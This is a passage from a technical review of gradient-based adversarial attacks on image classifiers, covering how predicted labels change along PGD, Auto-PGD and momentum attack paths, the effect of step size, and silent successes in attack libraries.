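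Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then drew an arrow from each class to the label that most of its images received. The arrows formed separate clusters, and nearly all the arrows in each cluster pointed to the same label, which they called a dominant label. The algorithm does not favour particular labels, so they hypothesised that dominant labels have large decision regions, which many images can reach. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) repeated the experiment on the smaller VOC2012 collection and also found dominant labels. Similarity also played a part in that collection, since labels from the same category, such as "cat" and "dog", were strongly linked.

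A more recent result suggests that region size is not the whole explanation. In *Almost for Free*, Warnecke and Rieck (2026) trained a 5×5-pixel image filter to produce errors on any image in a single pass. With a weak filter, 39.1% of the successful attacks on a ResNet-50 ended in "window screen", and no other class had more than 1.6%. With a stronger filter, 20.1% ended in "swing" and 10.4% in "mountain bike". The five most common labels for each filter did not overlap. If large regions alone made labels dominant, the same network should have produced similar lists for both filters. The weak filter's list also included "spider web" and "harp", which, like window screens, have fine repeated lines, so the texture a filter adds may matter too.

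A perturbation computed for one image can follow the gradient towards whichever class is near that image, which is probably why PGD on ordinary photographs shows no comparable concentration in a few labels. However, *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Hyperspectral Image* (2025) reports that when adversarially trained classifiers were tested on hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths at each point, errors from several classes collapsed into a single label ("Meadows" in one dataset). Errors on ordinary aerial and satellite photographs were spread more evenly.

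### Classifiers built on CLIP

CLIP can classify an image by comparing it with the class names and choosing the most similar one, so it needs no fixed output for each class. The similarities serve as logits. *CLIPure* (2025) compared these similarities for clean and attacked images. For clean images, they changed little from one ranked class to the next, but attacked images had an abnormally high similarity to the top-ranked class, which was wrong. In one example, an attack had moved an airplane to "truck", another kind of vehicle. This high similarity suggests that attacks on CLIP push images well past the boundary of the wrong class.

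*One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) used CLIP as the substitute model in a targeted transfer attack on seven other CIFAR-100 classifiers. On average, 93.6% of the attacks aimed at "bicycle" succeeded, but only 40.5% of those aimed at "road" did. The researchers attribute the difference to classifiers recognising some classes by colours or broad shading, which small perturbations imitate badly. The difficulty of reaching a class also depends heavily on the classifier under attack. Attacks aimed at "road" succeeded 14.6% of the time against a ResNet and 93.1% of the time against a vision transformer.

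## Why are the labels in between hard to predict?

PGD is deterministic once its starting point is fixed, so two runs from the same point on the same network pass through the same labels in the same order. Running the attack and recording the label at every iterate reveals this sequence. Predicting the sequence is harder because it means working it out from the original image without running the attack.

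In a linear classifier, the labels in between can be predicted as long as the image moves in a straight line. Suppose the label is B at one point on the line and C at a later one. C's logit must have overtaken B's between the two points, and because each logit changes at a constant rate, B's must also have been higher at the start. The labels therefore appear in descending order of their original logits. If the logits start at 5 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 0 for "frog", the label can go from "cat" to "dog" to "frog", or skip "dog", but it can't become "dog" after "frog". The rate at which each logit changes determines which classes are skipped and how far the image moves before each change of label.

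An attack on a deep network can break this rule, because the slopes change on the way and the path bends.

### Two recorded sequences

In *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2018) published two short label sequences for a network that classifies handwritten digits. For one of them, they computed a single gradient-based pattern for an image of a 1 and added it to the image at three strengths. The label was "1" at a strength of 0.05, "7" at 0.1 and "8" at 0.2. A different image of a 1 kept its label at 0.2.

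An image's original label only roughly predicts the label it will end up with. When Wei and colleagues ran the fast gradient sign method at a strength of 0.2 on all 1,135 test images of a 1, 52.4% were labeled "8", 12.3% were labeled "2", and no other digit reached 10%.

The other sequence comes from a targeted attack meant to turn a 1 into an 8. At each step, the attack picks the pixel that most favours the target over the other classes and sets it to full brightness. The label stayed "1" for eight steps, changed to "4" at the ninth and reached "8" at the tenth. These are some of the logits along the way:

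| Steps taken | Logit of "1" | Logit of "4" | Logit of "8" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 788 | −697 | −507 | 1 |
| 2 | 329 | −288 | −339 | 1 |
| 4 | 228 | −99 | −617 | 1 |
| 8 | 94 | −47 | −443 | 1 |
| 9 | −119 | −2 | −57 | 4 |
| 10 | −148 | −34 | −11 | 8 |

The logit of "4" started below that of "8", yet "4" became the predicted label first, which could not happen on a straight path through a linear classifier. The ninth pixel raised the logit of "8" by 386, leaving it only 55 below that of "4". A slightly different pixel might have taken the image straight from "1" to "8". Softmax still gave "4" a probability of almost 1, because a gap of 55 between logits is very large for softmax. A network can therefore be very confident in an intermediate label that only narrowly beat another.

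### How many regions lie close to an image?

A decision region can consist of many separate pockets. If many pockets with different labels surround an image, a small change in the perturbation's direction could lead to a different label. Fort (2023) tried to estimate the number of these pockets in *Multi-attacks*.

A multi-attack is a single perturbation that changes the labels of many images, each to its own target class. Fort averaged the targeted cross-entropy loss over all the images and minimised it with Adam, a standard optimiser. He used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with CIFAR-10 pictures enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels. After 200 steps, one perturbation could change the label of every image in a batch of about 160 to its target.

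His estimate comes from a simple model. Suppose N pockets surround each image, and each pocket is equally likely to have any of the C labels. A perturbation that takes every image into some pocket then gives one particular image its target label with probability 1/C, and gives all n images their targets with probability (1/C)ⁿ. With N pockets to try, the expected number of successes is N/Cⁿ. For this to be at least 1, N must be at least Cⁿ, so the largest n that an attacker can achieve gives the estimate

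N ≈ Cⁿ

With 1,000 classes and 100 images, N is about 10³⁰⁰. Fort writes the estimate as 10^O(100), meaning the exponent is roughly in the hundreds.

He also looked for single directions that pass through a chosen series of labels. For one airplane image, he found a perturbation P such that adding P gave class 111, 2P gave class 222, 3P gave 333, 4P gave 444 and 5P gave 555. The labels also held between these multiples, so each class occupied a stretch of the line. Another line, starting from an image of a container ship, ran through classes 0, 100, 200 and so on up to 900. In a linear classifier, these ten classes could appear in that order only if their original logits had the same order. For ten classes chosen by number, the chance of that is about 1 in 3.6 million.

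Along other directions, the predicted label changes once and then stays the same over a long distance. Fort found one that changed the label of a bird picture to "nematode" at P and kept it there up to about 160P, although he had optimised the direction only up to 60P.

The estimate of N assumes that all labels are equally likely and that the pockets around one image are unrelated to those around another. However, the wrong labels that Ozbulak and colleagues recorded came mostly from a handful of classes per image, so they were not equally likely. The perturbations were also large. The airplane picture had only 32 by 32 pixels, which requires bigger changes to each pixel, and even at 224 by 224 the largest changes in Fort's experiments were well above 8/255. There may be far fewer pockets within an ordinary limit on perturbation size.

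Fort optimised each direction to produce the labels he wanted. His results show that paths through long, arbitrary series of labels exist, but PGD isn't designed to find such paths, and the experiment didn't measure how often it does so by chance.

### Slices through the decision regions

In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) mapped the labels that five ImageNet networks gave to images around a photograph of an anemone fish. They made these images by adding varying amounts of two perpendicular directions to the photograph: the gradient direction of a network called VGG-16 and a random direction. Each image is a point on a plane, and for each network they coloured the points by the label it gave.

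The correct label filled only a central area, which was narrower along the gradient than along the random direction. Each map contained between 9 and 21 different labels, so at least 979 of the 1,000 classes were missing from each one. This is consistent with Fort's estimate, because a plane is a tiny sample of a space with about 150,000 dimensions, and Fort searched that space for the labels he wanted. But an attack confined to one plane would have few labels to pass through.

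Close to the photograph, the networks' labels partly matched. The first wrong label along the gradient was "orange" for all three ResNets, which differ mainly in number of layers. Farther out, even the ResNets gave different labels. Liu and colleagues also found partial agreement when they attacked 100 images on VGG-16 and compared the mistakes of each pair of networks. When two networks both mislabelled an image, they gave it the same wrong label in 13% to 40% of cases, depending on the pair. That is far above chance with 999 wrong classes, but the labels still differed in most cases.

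The maps also contain irregularities that no linear classifier could produce. VGG-16's map had a small patch of wrong labels inside the correct region. For another photograph, Liu and colleagues moved in a straight line along VGG-16's gradient and recorded ResNet-152's label. The label became wrong, then correct, then wrong, then correct, and finally stayed wrong. Because the label can change back in this way, they searched for the smallest successful perturbation by testing closely spaced distances. Repeatedly halving the interval would have been faster, but it works only if the label changes once.

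### Turning gradients and near-ties

On the maps, moving against the gradient also reached a boundary much sooner than moving in the random direction, even though it should make the correct label safer. Liu and colleagues explain that the gradient changes direction so much with distance that the original direction stops helping the correct class. An attack that recalculates the gradient at each step follows these changes, so its path turns.

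Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, measured how much the gradient turns between steps on small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of greyscale clothing images. He recorded 20 steps of PGD on 3,000 correctly classified images per network, with a budget of 0.1 and a step size of 0.025. He compared successive gradients by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. At the first step, the average similarity was 0.758 (an angle of about 41°) for a network adversarially trained with a budget of 0.1, and 0.198 (about 79°) for one trained with a budget of 0.2. The second network's gradients changed direction less later in the attack.

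The sign function can turn a small change in the gradient into a large change in the step. If a pixel's slope changes from 0.0001 to −0.0001, its next move changes from a full step up to a full step down. If we treat the slopes as draws from a bell curve, the share of pixels that reverse is roughly the angle between the gradients divided by 180°. This share is about 23% at 41° and 44% at 79°, close to the 50% expected for two unrelated gradients. Even at 8°, where the cosine is 0.99, about 140 of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image would reverse.

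The pixels that reverse are mostly those with slopes near zero, which barely affect the loss. But a slope can be near zero because two wrong classes have equal and opposite effects on it, and then the reversal determines which of the two becomes more likely.

Suppose a linear classifier for CIFAR-10 images has weights of 0 for the correct class A, weights of either 0.05 or −0.05 for class B, and the negatives of B's weights for class C. If B's logit starts 0.001 higher than C's, the attack changes every pixel in the direction that raises B's logit. One step of 1/255 raises B's logit by 0.6 and lowers C's by 0.6, which puts B ahead by about 1.2. If C had started 0.001 ahead, a step of the same size would have put C ahead by about 1.2. Later steps keep increasing the lead, so two nearly identical starting points end in different classes.

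A near-tie can make the predicted label hard to foresee even when the classifier is linear. An exact calculation would still predict it, but a slight error in the logits would give the wrong class. Two classes in a real network are unlikely to be such exact opposites, so one's lead over the other would normally grow more slowly.

### Returning to the original label

Images near a decision boundary can easily return to the label they lost. Some attacks look for the smallest change that produces an error, so they leave the image barely across the boundary. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) uses this to repair altered images. It attacks the image a second time, lowering the logit of the wrong class so that the image crosses back into its original region. The method assumes that the image is close to the boundary and that the network is nearly linear there.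 Recovering the original label is harder when an image fits these assumptions less well.

Random noise can have the same effect. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) started from images altered by the Carlini-Wagner attack and gradually added noise. The correct label came back very early. Fewer images regained the correct label after a targeted attack than after an untargeted one.

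These returns required a new perturbation after the attack had finished. *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification* (2020) describes an image losing and regaining a label during the attack itself. A targeted attack first moved the image some way into the target's region. The next steps were meant to shrink the perturbation while keeping the image there, but the image sometimes left for a single iteration before returning. In a record of the labels, another label would then appear between occurrences of the target label.

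PGD is less likely to stay near a boundary, because its objective doesn't reward smaller perturbations. After the first misclassification, an untargeted run usually returns to the original label only if a step overshoots or the slopes change enough to favour the original class again.

### How often does the leading wrong class change?

The closest thing to a large count of label changes comes from research on stronger attacks. *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (Yamamura, Sato and colleagues, 2022) compared APGD, the self-adjusting PGD in AutoAttack, with its own method, ACG. At each step, ACG adds a multiple of its previous direction to the current gradient and follows the sign of the result. Both attacks used the Carlini-Wagner loss, and the researchers recorded which wrong class had the highest logit at each of 100 steps.

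On CIFAR-10 classifiers built to resist attack, the two methods behaved very differently:

| | APGD | ACG |
|---|---|---|
| Images whose leading wrong class changed at least once | 1.36% | 42.47% |
| Average number of changes per image | 0.02 | 2.14 |

These figures set an upper limit on how many images took two different wrong labels, because an image's leading wrong class must change between the two. They aren't counts of label changes, since the leading wrong class can also change while the image still has its correct label. Under APGD, the limit is 1.36% of images. The attack succeeded on about 42% of images, so even if all those changes occurred among its successes, only about 3% of the successes could have involved a second wrong label. For ACG, the limit is too high to be informative. The limit doesn't cover returns to the correct label, which can happen without any change in the leading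 wrong class.

This is good evidence that most APGD paths on these classifiers are simple. The result may not carry over to datasets such as ImageNet, which has a thousand classes to CIFAR-10's ten. It may also not carry over to the cross-entropy loss, which pulls towards all the wrong classes at once, whereas the Carlini-Wagner loss strengthens whichever wrong class is already ahead.

For most images, ACG and APGD ended with the same leading wrong class. When both attacks succeeded, this class differed in only 6.18% of cases. But among the 0.68% of images on which only ACG succeeded, it differed in 96.14% of cases. Switching classes seems to matter mainly for a few difficult images, where the attack cannot reach the class that leads at first.

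ACG also moved the image farther between iterates than APGD, whose projection often returned the image almost to where it had been. In *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, Yamamura, Oe and colleagues (2024) therefore changed ACG's directions and step sizes to lengthen its moves. More images then had three or more leading wrong classes during an attack, and fewer had only one. The new version also outperformed ACG on all ten ImageNet classifiers tested. The researchers conclude that longer moves lead to more varied classes, although their class counts don't separate the effect of the new directions from that of the new step sizes.

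### Different random starts

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points in a ball around each of several images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and from CIFAR-10. For each image, the final losses were similar, with no outliers, but the final images were about as far apart as random points in the ball, and their perturbations were nearly perpendicular to one another.

In a linear classifier with a constant gradient, every run would end at the same corner of the box, so these angles show that the endpoint depends heavily on the start. The label may depend much less on the start. Suppose every perturbation has a cosine of 0.2 with the one direction that changes the label, and is otherwise random. In 3,072 dimensions, that is about 11 times the typical cosine for a random perturbation, so the effect on the label could be decisive. Yet any two of these perturbations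 would still be about 88° apart.

Mądry and colleagues did not report the final labels, and similar losses do not determine what those labels were. If the correct class has a probability of 1%, the cross-entropy loss is the same whether the remaining 99% belongs mostly to "dog" or mostly to "frog".

Later tests show that changing the starting point rarely affects whether an attack succeeds. In 2022, Yamamura and colleagues ran APGD on 64 robust classifiers, once from the centre of the ball and then from four random points. The extra runs raised the success rate by less than one percentage point on every classifier. But an attack that succeeds from every starting point can still produce different wrong labels, which the success rate doesn't measure.

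### The case for predictability

For short paths, the original logits are already a good guide. Li, Sánchez-Matilla and colleagues (2022), in *On the reversibility of adversarial attacks*, attacked a ResNet-50 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as rooms and landscapes. They checked how the network had ranked the wrong label before the attack:

| Original rank of the wrong label | Fast gradient sign attack | DeepFool |
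|---|---|---|
| Second | 41.10% | 65.79% |
| Third | 17.02% | 18.42% |
| Fourth | 9.61% | 5.26% |
| Fifth | 6.14% | 2.63% |
| Any of these four | 73.87% | 92.10% |

If all 364 wrong labels were equally likely, each rank would get about 0.3%. DeepFool's labels are easier to guess, as expected, since it stops at the first boundary it crosses.

The pattern weakens when the attack has to go further. In another test, on the older network AlexNet, Li and colleagues tried to guess an image's original label from its wrong one, using a record of earlier attacks. They were right 15.8% of the time after an ordinary gradient sign attack, but only 8.3% of the time when they required the wrong class to reach a probability of at least 0.9. They believe that the usual wrong class often cannot reach such a high probability, so the attack moves on to a less predictable one. If so, the first wrong label is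 easier to predict than later ones, as the maps by Liu and colleagues also suggest.

Some long paths may be predictable too. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) studies directions along which a network's decision boundary curves strongly, and argues that moving images far enough along one of them pushes them deeper into one particular class, whatever class they started in.

The near-linearity that Melamed and colleagues measured also makes the first wrong label easier to calculate than later ones. Reaching each further boundary usually takes a longer path, and the slopes can change more along it.

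### What a study of label sequences would record

No study seems to have reported the predicted label at every step for a large number of images. Durgule saved complete paths but reported only the step at which the model first misclassified each image. Yamamura and colleagues tracked the highest-scoring wrong class instead of the predicted label.

To fill this gap, a study could save all the logits at every step, because they give both the predicted label and the differences between class scores. For 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and 100 steps, that is 10 million numbers, or about 40 megabytes. Researchers could then count how many images take an intermediate label and how many return to their original one, and measure how close the competing classes were at each change.

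Researchers could test sensitivity to the starting image by attacking pairs of images that differ by one intensity level in a few pixels. The average rate at which the two images' paths separate during the attack is called a Lyapunov exponent, and a positive value is a standard sign of chaos. For studying labels, it would be at least as useful to count the steps before the two images first receive different labels.

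Researchers could measure predictability by comparing each sequence of labels with guesses made from the original image, such as the order of its logits or of the distances that DeepFool estimates. They could also run the attack on each image from many random starts. If an image's most common sequence appears in only 70% of its runs, no guess based on the original image alone can be right in more than 70% of them.

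## What does the step size change?

In the example with two pixels and classes A, B and C, the budget was 2 and each step moved both pixels by 0.4. With ten steps of 0.2 instead, the label is A for the first two steps, B from the third and C from the eighth. A single step of 2 changes the label directly from A to C.

The image travels along the same straight line in both cases, but the larger step checks the label at fewer points along it. The label is B from t = 0.5 to t = 1.5, so an attack with steps shorter than 1 always lands there at least once, while a longer step can jump over it. The step size also affects when a label first appears in the record: B appears at the second step of 0.4 but at the third step of 0.2. It is therefore better to compare runs with different step sizes by the distance each pixel has moved than by the number of steps.

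In a nonlinear network, the step size can change the path itself. In the ReLU version of the example, A's logit starts to rise steeply after t = 1. With steps of 0.4, the image ends up alternating between t = 0.8 and t = 1.2, and the label is B at both. With steps of 0.7, it alternates between t = 0.7, where the label is B, and t = 1.4, where the label is A again because A's logit is 4.6 and B's is 4.4. The attack then succeeds only if it stops after an odd number of steps.

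A researcher can tell the two effects apart by classifying closely spaced images between consecutive iterates. In the linear example, this reveals B halfway along the single large step. If two runs still pass through different labels when checked this way, they took different paths.

### One step against many

Kurakin and colleagues compared the fast gradient sign method with their basic iterative method on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They attacked Inception v3, a classifier from 2015, with budgets from 2 to 128 levels out of 255. At the smallest budget, the fast gradient sign method's single step halved top-1 accuracy, the share of images whose predicted label is correct. Accuracy barely fell further until the budget reached 32 levels, then declined slowly to almost zero at 128, where the noise also hides the picture from people. The iterative method, which moved each pixel by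 one level per step, lowered accuracy more than the single step at budgets below 48, but larger budgets did not lower it further.

A second paper by Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), gives exact figures for small budgets. In the rows below, both attacks targeted the class to which Inception v3 gave the lowest probability, and any wrong label counted as an error.

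| Budget (levels) | Top-1 accuracy, one step | Top-1 accuracy, steps of one level |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78.4% | 78.3% |
| 2 | 30.8% | 23.3% |
| 4 | 27.2% | 5.5% |
| 8 | 27.2% | 1.8% |
| 16 | 29.5% | 0.7% |

At a budget of 2 levels, the iterative attack takes only two or three steps and has a small advantage over the single-step attack. At 16 levels, it takes twenty steps and fools the network on nearly every image, while the single-step attack does slightly worse than it did at 8.

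Dong, Liao and colleagues, in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2018), found a similar decline for untargeted attacks. On 1,000 ImageNet images, the success rate of a single-step attack against Inception v3 fell at large budgets. They attribute this mainly to the decision boundary not being linear over such distances. At a budget of 16 levels, one step fooled the network on 72.3% of the images, while ten steps of 1.6 levels fooled it on all of them. The untargeted iterative attack in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* was much weaker, leaving accuracy at 25.9% with the same budget. Both iterative attacks had enough steps to reach the budget, so step size does not obviously explain the difference.

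More recent work confirms that a few steps are enough against a classifier with no defence. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) attacked an undefended ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a budget of 4/255 and steps of 1/255. The median image changed label after three steps, so at least half of the images changed label before any pixel had reached its limit.

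### Why a large step overshoots

A gradient step relies on a straight-line forecast of the loss, and the forecast gets worse with distance. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) uses a standard bound on the error. If g is the gradient, and it changes by at most c per unit of distance, then a step s changes the loss by at most

g·s + (c/2) ‖s‖₂²

The term g·s is the forecast change in the loss, and (c/2) ‖s‖₂² is the largest possible error in that forecast. The error can be positive or negative, so the change in the loss is at least g·s − (c/2) ‖s‖₂².

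Suppose an image has n pixels whose slopes have an average size of m, and no pixel reaches its limit during the step. A sign step of size α then has a forecast gain of αmn and a possible error of cnα²/2. Doubling the step size doubles the forecast gain but quadruples the possible error. The loss is certain to rise only if α is below 2m/c.

Many small steps are safer than one large one because the possible error in the linear approximation of the loss grows with the square of the step size. If an attacker divides a step of ε into T equal steps, the possible error of each is T² times smaller, so the total is T times smaller. A fixed step size can also work well at first and fail later, because the slopes shrink near a peak of the loss and the largest safe step shrinks with them.

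The bound assumes that the gradient changes gradually. In a ReLU network the gradient can jump, so the bound is only a rough guide. In a linear classifier, no sign step, however large, can lower the loss.

### Choosing a fixed step size

A pixel that starts at its original value can reach its limit only if the step size times the number of steps is at least ε. After a random start, the pixel may have to move up to 2ε, because the noise may have put it at the opposite limit. Dong and colleagues used a step size of ε/T, where T is the number of steps, which is just enough for a pixel that starts at its original value and never reverses, but one step in the wrong direction leaves it two steps short.

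Durgule used 20 steps, each a quarter of the budget ε, and described this step size as consistent with common practice. It lets each pixel travel a total distance of 5ε, or two and a half times the width of the box, so a pixel can reverse direction several times and still reach its limit.

When the steps are too small, the attack never uses its full budget. In the A, B, C example, ten steps of 0.1 end at t = 1, where the label is B, although the budget of 2 would have let the image reach C. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) encountered this problem when attacking network traffic classifiers. PGD was weaker than a single gradient step, so the researchers tried five step sizes from 0.005 to 0.1, with ten steps each. PGD became stronger with every increase and overtook the single step at sizes of 0.05 and above. With a budget of 0.3, for example, ten steps of 0.02 add up to only 0.2, while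 ten steps of 0.05 are enough to use the full budget. The paper describes the effect as specific to normalised tabular data, but the same arithmetic applies to images.

Steps can also be too large. With a step size of 2ε, every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves to one of its two limits, wherever it was before. The attack then jumps between corners of the box and never tests the images inside it. Croce and Hein compare this to a random search that uses some information from the gradient.

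### Auto-PGD

Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD so that the user would not have to choose a step size. The user sets only the number of steps, and the algorithm starts with large steps to explore the box, then shortens them when progress slows. It works as follows:

1. The first step has size 2ε.
2. Each later step mixes the usual PGD move with the previous move. If z is where an ordinary PGD step would take the image, the next iterate is

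   xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + 0.75 (z − xₜ) + 0.25 (xₜ − xₜ₋₁) )

3. At fixed checkpoints, the algorithm halves the step size if either of two conditions holds. One is that fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. The other is that the step size did not change at the last checkpoint and the highest loss so far has not improved since then.
4. After each halving, the attack restarts from the image with the highest loss so far.
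5. At the end, the algorithm returns the image with the highest loss, which need not be the last iterate.

The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the steps. The next interval is 19% of the steps, and each later one is 3 percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6%. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints are therefore at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. With a budget of 8 levels, the step size starts at 16 levels. If the algorithm halves it at each of the first seven checkpoints, it falls to an eighth of a level.

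These rules affect the record of labels. The first step takes the image to a corner of the box, so in the A, B, C example Auto-PGD goes directly to C and B never appears. This may be one reason Yamamura and colleagues saw the leading wrong class change on so few images under this attack. A restart from the best image can also change the label without any gradient step. Because the checkpoints depend on the total number of steps, a run of 100 steps and a run of 1,000 can differ after step 22, when the shorter run may halve its step size.

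Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with PGD at three fixed step sizes, giving every attack 100 steps and five restarts. The table shows robust accuracy for five classifiers under the cross-entropy loss, with the fixed-step attacks run without momentum. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack, but the figures don't show which wrong label the classifier predicted.

| Classifier | ε/10 | ε/4 | 2ε | Auto-PGD |
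|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 44.93% | 44.83% | 46.46% | 44.56% |
| "Free" adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 44.45% | 45.60% | 48.83% | 43.30% |
| Robust ResNet-50, ImageNet | 31.5% | 31.4% | 34.0% | 30.9% |
| Feature scattering, CIFAR-10 | 67.38% | 66.79% | 57.31% | 62.03% |
| Restricted hidden space, CIFAR-10 | 17.04% | 13.79% | 4.39% | 4.48% |

For the first three classifiers, the results for ε/10 and ε/4 differ by at most about one percentage point, and steps of 2ε do worst. For the last two, steps of 2ε do far better than the two smaller sizes, though Auto-PGD almost matches them on the last classifier. Croce and Hein think these defences probably distort the loss, making its gradient a poor guide, which would favour something closer to random search. Even the best figure for feature scattering is far too high, since the full AutoAttack reduced its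 robust accuracy to 36.64%.

Auto-PGD beat the best of six fixed-step attacks (three step sizes, each with and without momentum) on 32 of 43 classifiers with the cross-entropy loss and on 37 with the Carlini-Wagner loss. The average gain was small. With the cross-entropy loss, robust accuracy averaged 54.00% under Auto-PGD and 54.84% under the best single fixed setting, steps of ε/4 with momentum. Doldo and colleagues later disputed that Auto-PGD has any advantage. It remains a standard test, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) relied on it to evaluate a new kind of network.

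### Momentum

The mixing rule in Auto-PGD is a form of momentum, which carries part of the earlier movement into each new step. Dong and colleagues had introduced another form in 2018, in an attack called MI-FGSM. It keeps a running total of past gradients and follows the sign of the total:

gₜ₊₁ = μ gₜ + ∇ₓL(xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓL(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

Gradients vary a good deal in size from step to step, so the method divides each one by the sum of its absolute slopes to put them all on the same scale. The number μ sets how much of the past gradients to keep. Dong and colleagues found that attacks transferred best to other networks when μ was about 1, which gives all past gradients equal weight.

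Suppose a pixel's rescaled slopes at the first three steps are 3, 2 and −1. Without momentum, the pixel's value rises twice and then falls. Momentum with μ = 1 uses the running totals, which are 3, 5 and 4, so the value rises all three times. Momentum therefore delays reversals and makes the path straighter. Dong and colleagues found that successive perturbations on Inception v3 pointed in more similar directions with momentum than without it.

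Momentum made almost no difference on the network under attack, where the ordinary iterative method already succeeded on nearly every image. It made a larger difference when Dong and colleagues tested the same images on other networks. Images computed on Inception v3 fooled Inception v4 in 28.2% of cases after a single step, 22.8% after ten ordinary steps and 48.8% after ten steps with momentum. Dong and colleagues suggest that an ordinary iterative attack easily gets stuck in small, exceptional decision regions that other networks do not share, like the isolated patches on the maps by Liu and colleagues. If they are right, attacks with momentum should also end less often on labels peculiar to one network. Their results do not test this, because they counted errors without recording which labels the networks predicted.

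### Pixels that go back and forth

Even with momentum, many pixels keep reversing. In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Gradient Relevance Attack* (2023), Zhu, Ren and colleagues ran five momentum-based attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, using ten steps of 1.6 levels and a limit of 16 levels per pixel. A pixel that always moved in the same direction would end 16 levels from its original value, but the average change was only 10 to 11 levels.

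Zhu and colleagues examined two of the attacks step by step to find out whether pixel values had stopped changing early or had moved back and forth. More than 95% of the pixels were still changing at the end, and more than half of the steps had the opposite sign to the previous step.

The two results also suggest when the reversals happen. An average change of 10 to 11 levels corresponds to about eight steps in one direction and two in the other. The two opposing steps can cause at most four reversals in nine opportunities, which is less than half, so reversals must be less common early in the attack. By the end, successive steps partly undo each other, as expected when a fixed step keeps overshooting a peak of the loss.

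Zhu and colleagues regard some reversal as useful, because a pixel that reverses direction is probably close to its best value. They therefore multiply a pixel's step size by 0.94 each time it reverses. After ten reversals, a pixel moves about half as far per step as one that has never reversed.

### Step sizes that shrink

*Adversarial examples attack based on random warm restart mechanism* (2021) lowers the step size on a cosine schedule, then raises it again and continues from the current image. The small steps refine the image, and the return to large steps is meant to help it escape a poor local maximum of the loss. The larger steps could also move the image across a class boundary that the small steps would not have crossed.

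More recent methods give each pixel its own schedule. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) adapts AdaGrad, an optimiser from neural network training, which takes smaller steps in a pixel as that pixel's past slopes accumulate. Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Decaying Steps*, explain the need for this by rewriting the sign step for a pixel with slope gᵢ:

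α · sign(gᵢ) = (α / |gᵢ|) · gᵢ

The sign method can be viewed as ordinary gradient ascent with a separate step size of α/|gᵢ| for each pixel. Near a peak, the slope approaches zero, so this step size grows without limit when it should shrink. Tao and colleagues prevent this by never letting any pixel's multiplier increase. They also divide the overall step size by the square root of the number of steps taken.

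They were motivated by a transfer attack from a ResNet-50 to Inception v3, in which the basic iterative method's success rate fell from 37.1% at two steps to 15.5% at twenty. They attribute the drop to overshooting. Dong and colleagues had attributed a similar drop to overfitting, where the perturbation becomes too specific to the network that supplied the gradients. Both could contribute. A drop on the second network is weak evidence that the attack was failing on the first.

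Tao and colleagues also proved that their method approaches the highest loss in the box at a rate of 1/√T, where T is the number of steps. The proof assumes that the loss is concave in the box, like a single smooth hill. A linear classifier's cross-entropy loss is instead convex and is highest at a corner of the box. Shrinking the steps then has little benefit and can leave the image short of that corner.

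## What changes as the attack runs for more steps?

In the two-pixel example with classes A, B and C, five steps of 0.4 change the image's predicted label from A to B and then to C. The classifier's confidence (the probability of the predicted label) starts at 0.72, dips around each label change and ends at 0.72.

Confidence has to dip whenever the label changes, because the top two classes are equally probable on a decision boundary and neither can have a probability above 0.5 there. Just after the first error, the wrong label is usually only slightly ahead. An untargeted attack then continues to lower the probability of the correct class, and most of that probability usually goes to one wrong class. Eventually, most pixels reach their limits and further steps change little. In the example, the final label is C whether the attack runs for 5 steps or 500.

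An attacker who stops at the first error therefore reports B with a confidence of 0.56, while one who runs all five steps reports C with a confidence of 0.72. Both reports are accurate, even though the image, classifier and budget are the same. On robust CIFAR-10 classifiers, the label at the first error and the label after the last step probably seldom differ, since Yamamura and colleagues found that the leading wrong class rarely changed under Auto-PGD. Even when the labels match, the confidence can differ because later steps push the image deeper into the wrong class's region.

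### Which image does the program return?

Many attack programs keep running after the first error. Doldo and colleagues note that the standard PGD code in three widely used libraries, Foolbox, cleverhans and ART, runs every step without checking whether the attack has already succeeded. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) found that these libraries and a fourth, Torchattacks, return the last image even if the classifier labels it correctly and mislabelled an earlier one. The paper calls this a silent success. It happens in the ReLU version of the two-pixel example, where steps of 0.7 make the label alternate between B and A. A ten-step attack ends on A, so the program reports a failure although five of its iterates had the wrong label.

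Pintor and colleagues ran PGD for 100 steps on 100 test images per classifier and counted silent successes, in which an image loses its correct label during the run but has it back at the end. They found none on an ordinary network or an adversarially trained one. Silent successes occurred on 23% of images for a defence whose loss fluctuates sharply between neighbouring images, and on 33% for one that randomly transforms each image before classifying it. The count would not include images that regained the label briefly and lost it again.

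Keeping the best image found during the run, as Auto-PGD does, prevents silent successes, in which the attack finds an adversarial image but returns a later one that is classified correctly. The best image can come from any step, so its label may differ from both the first wrong label and the last iterate's label.

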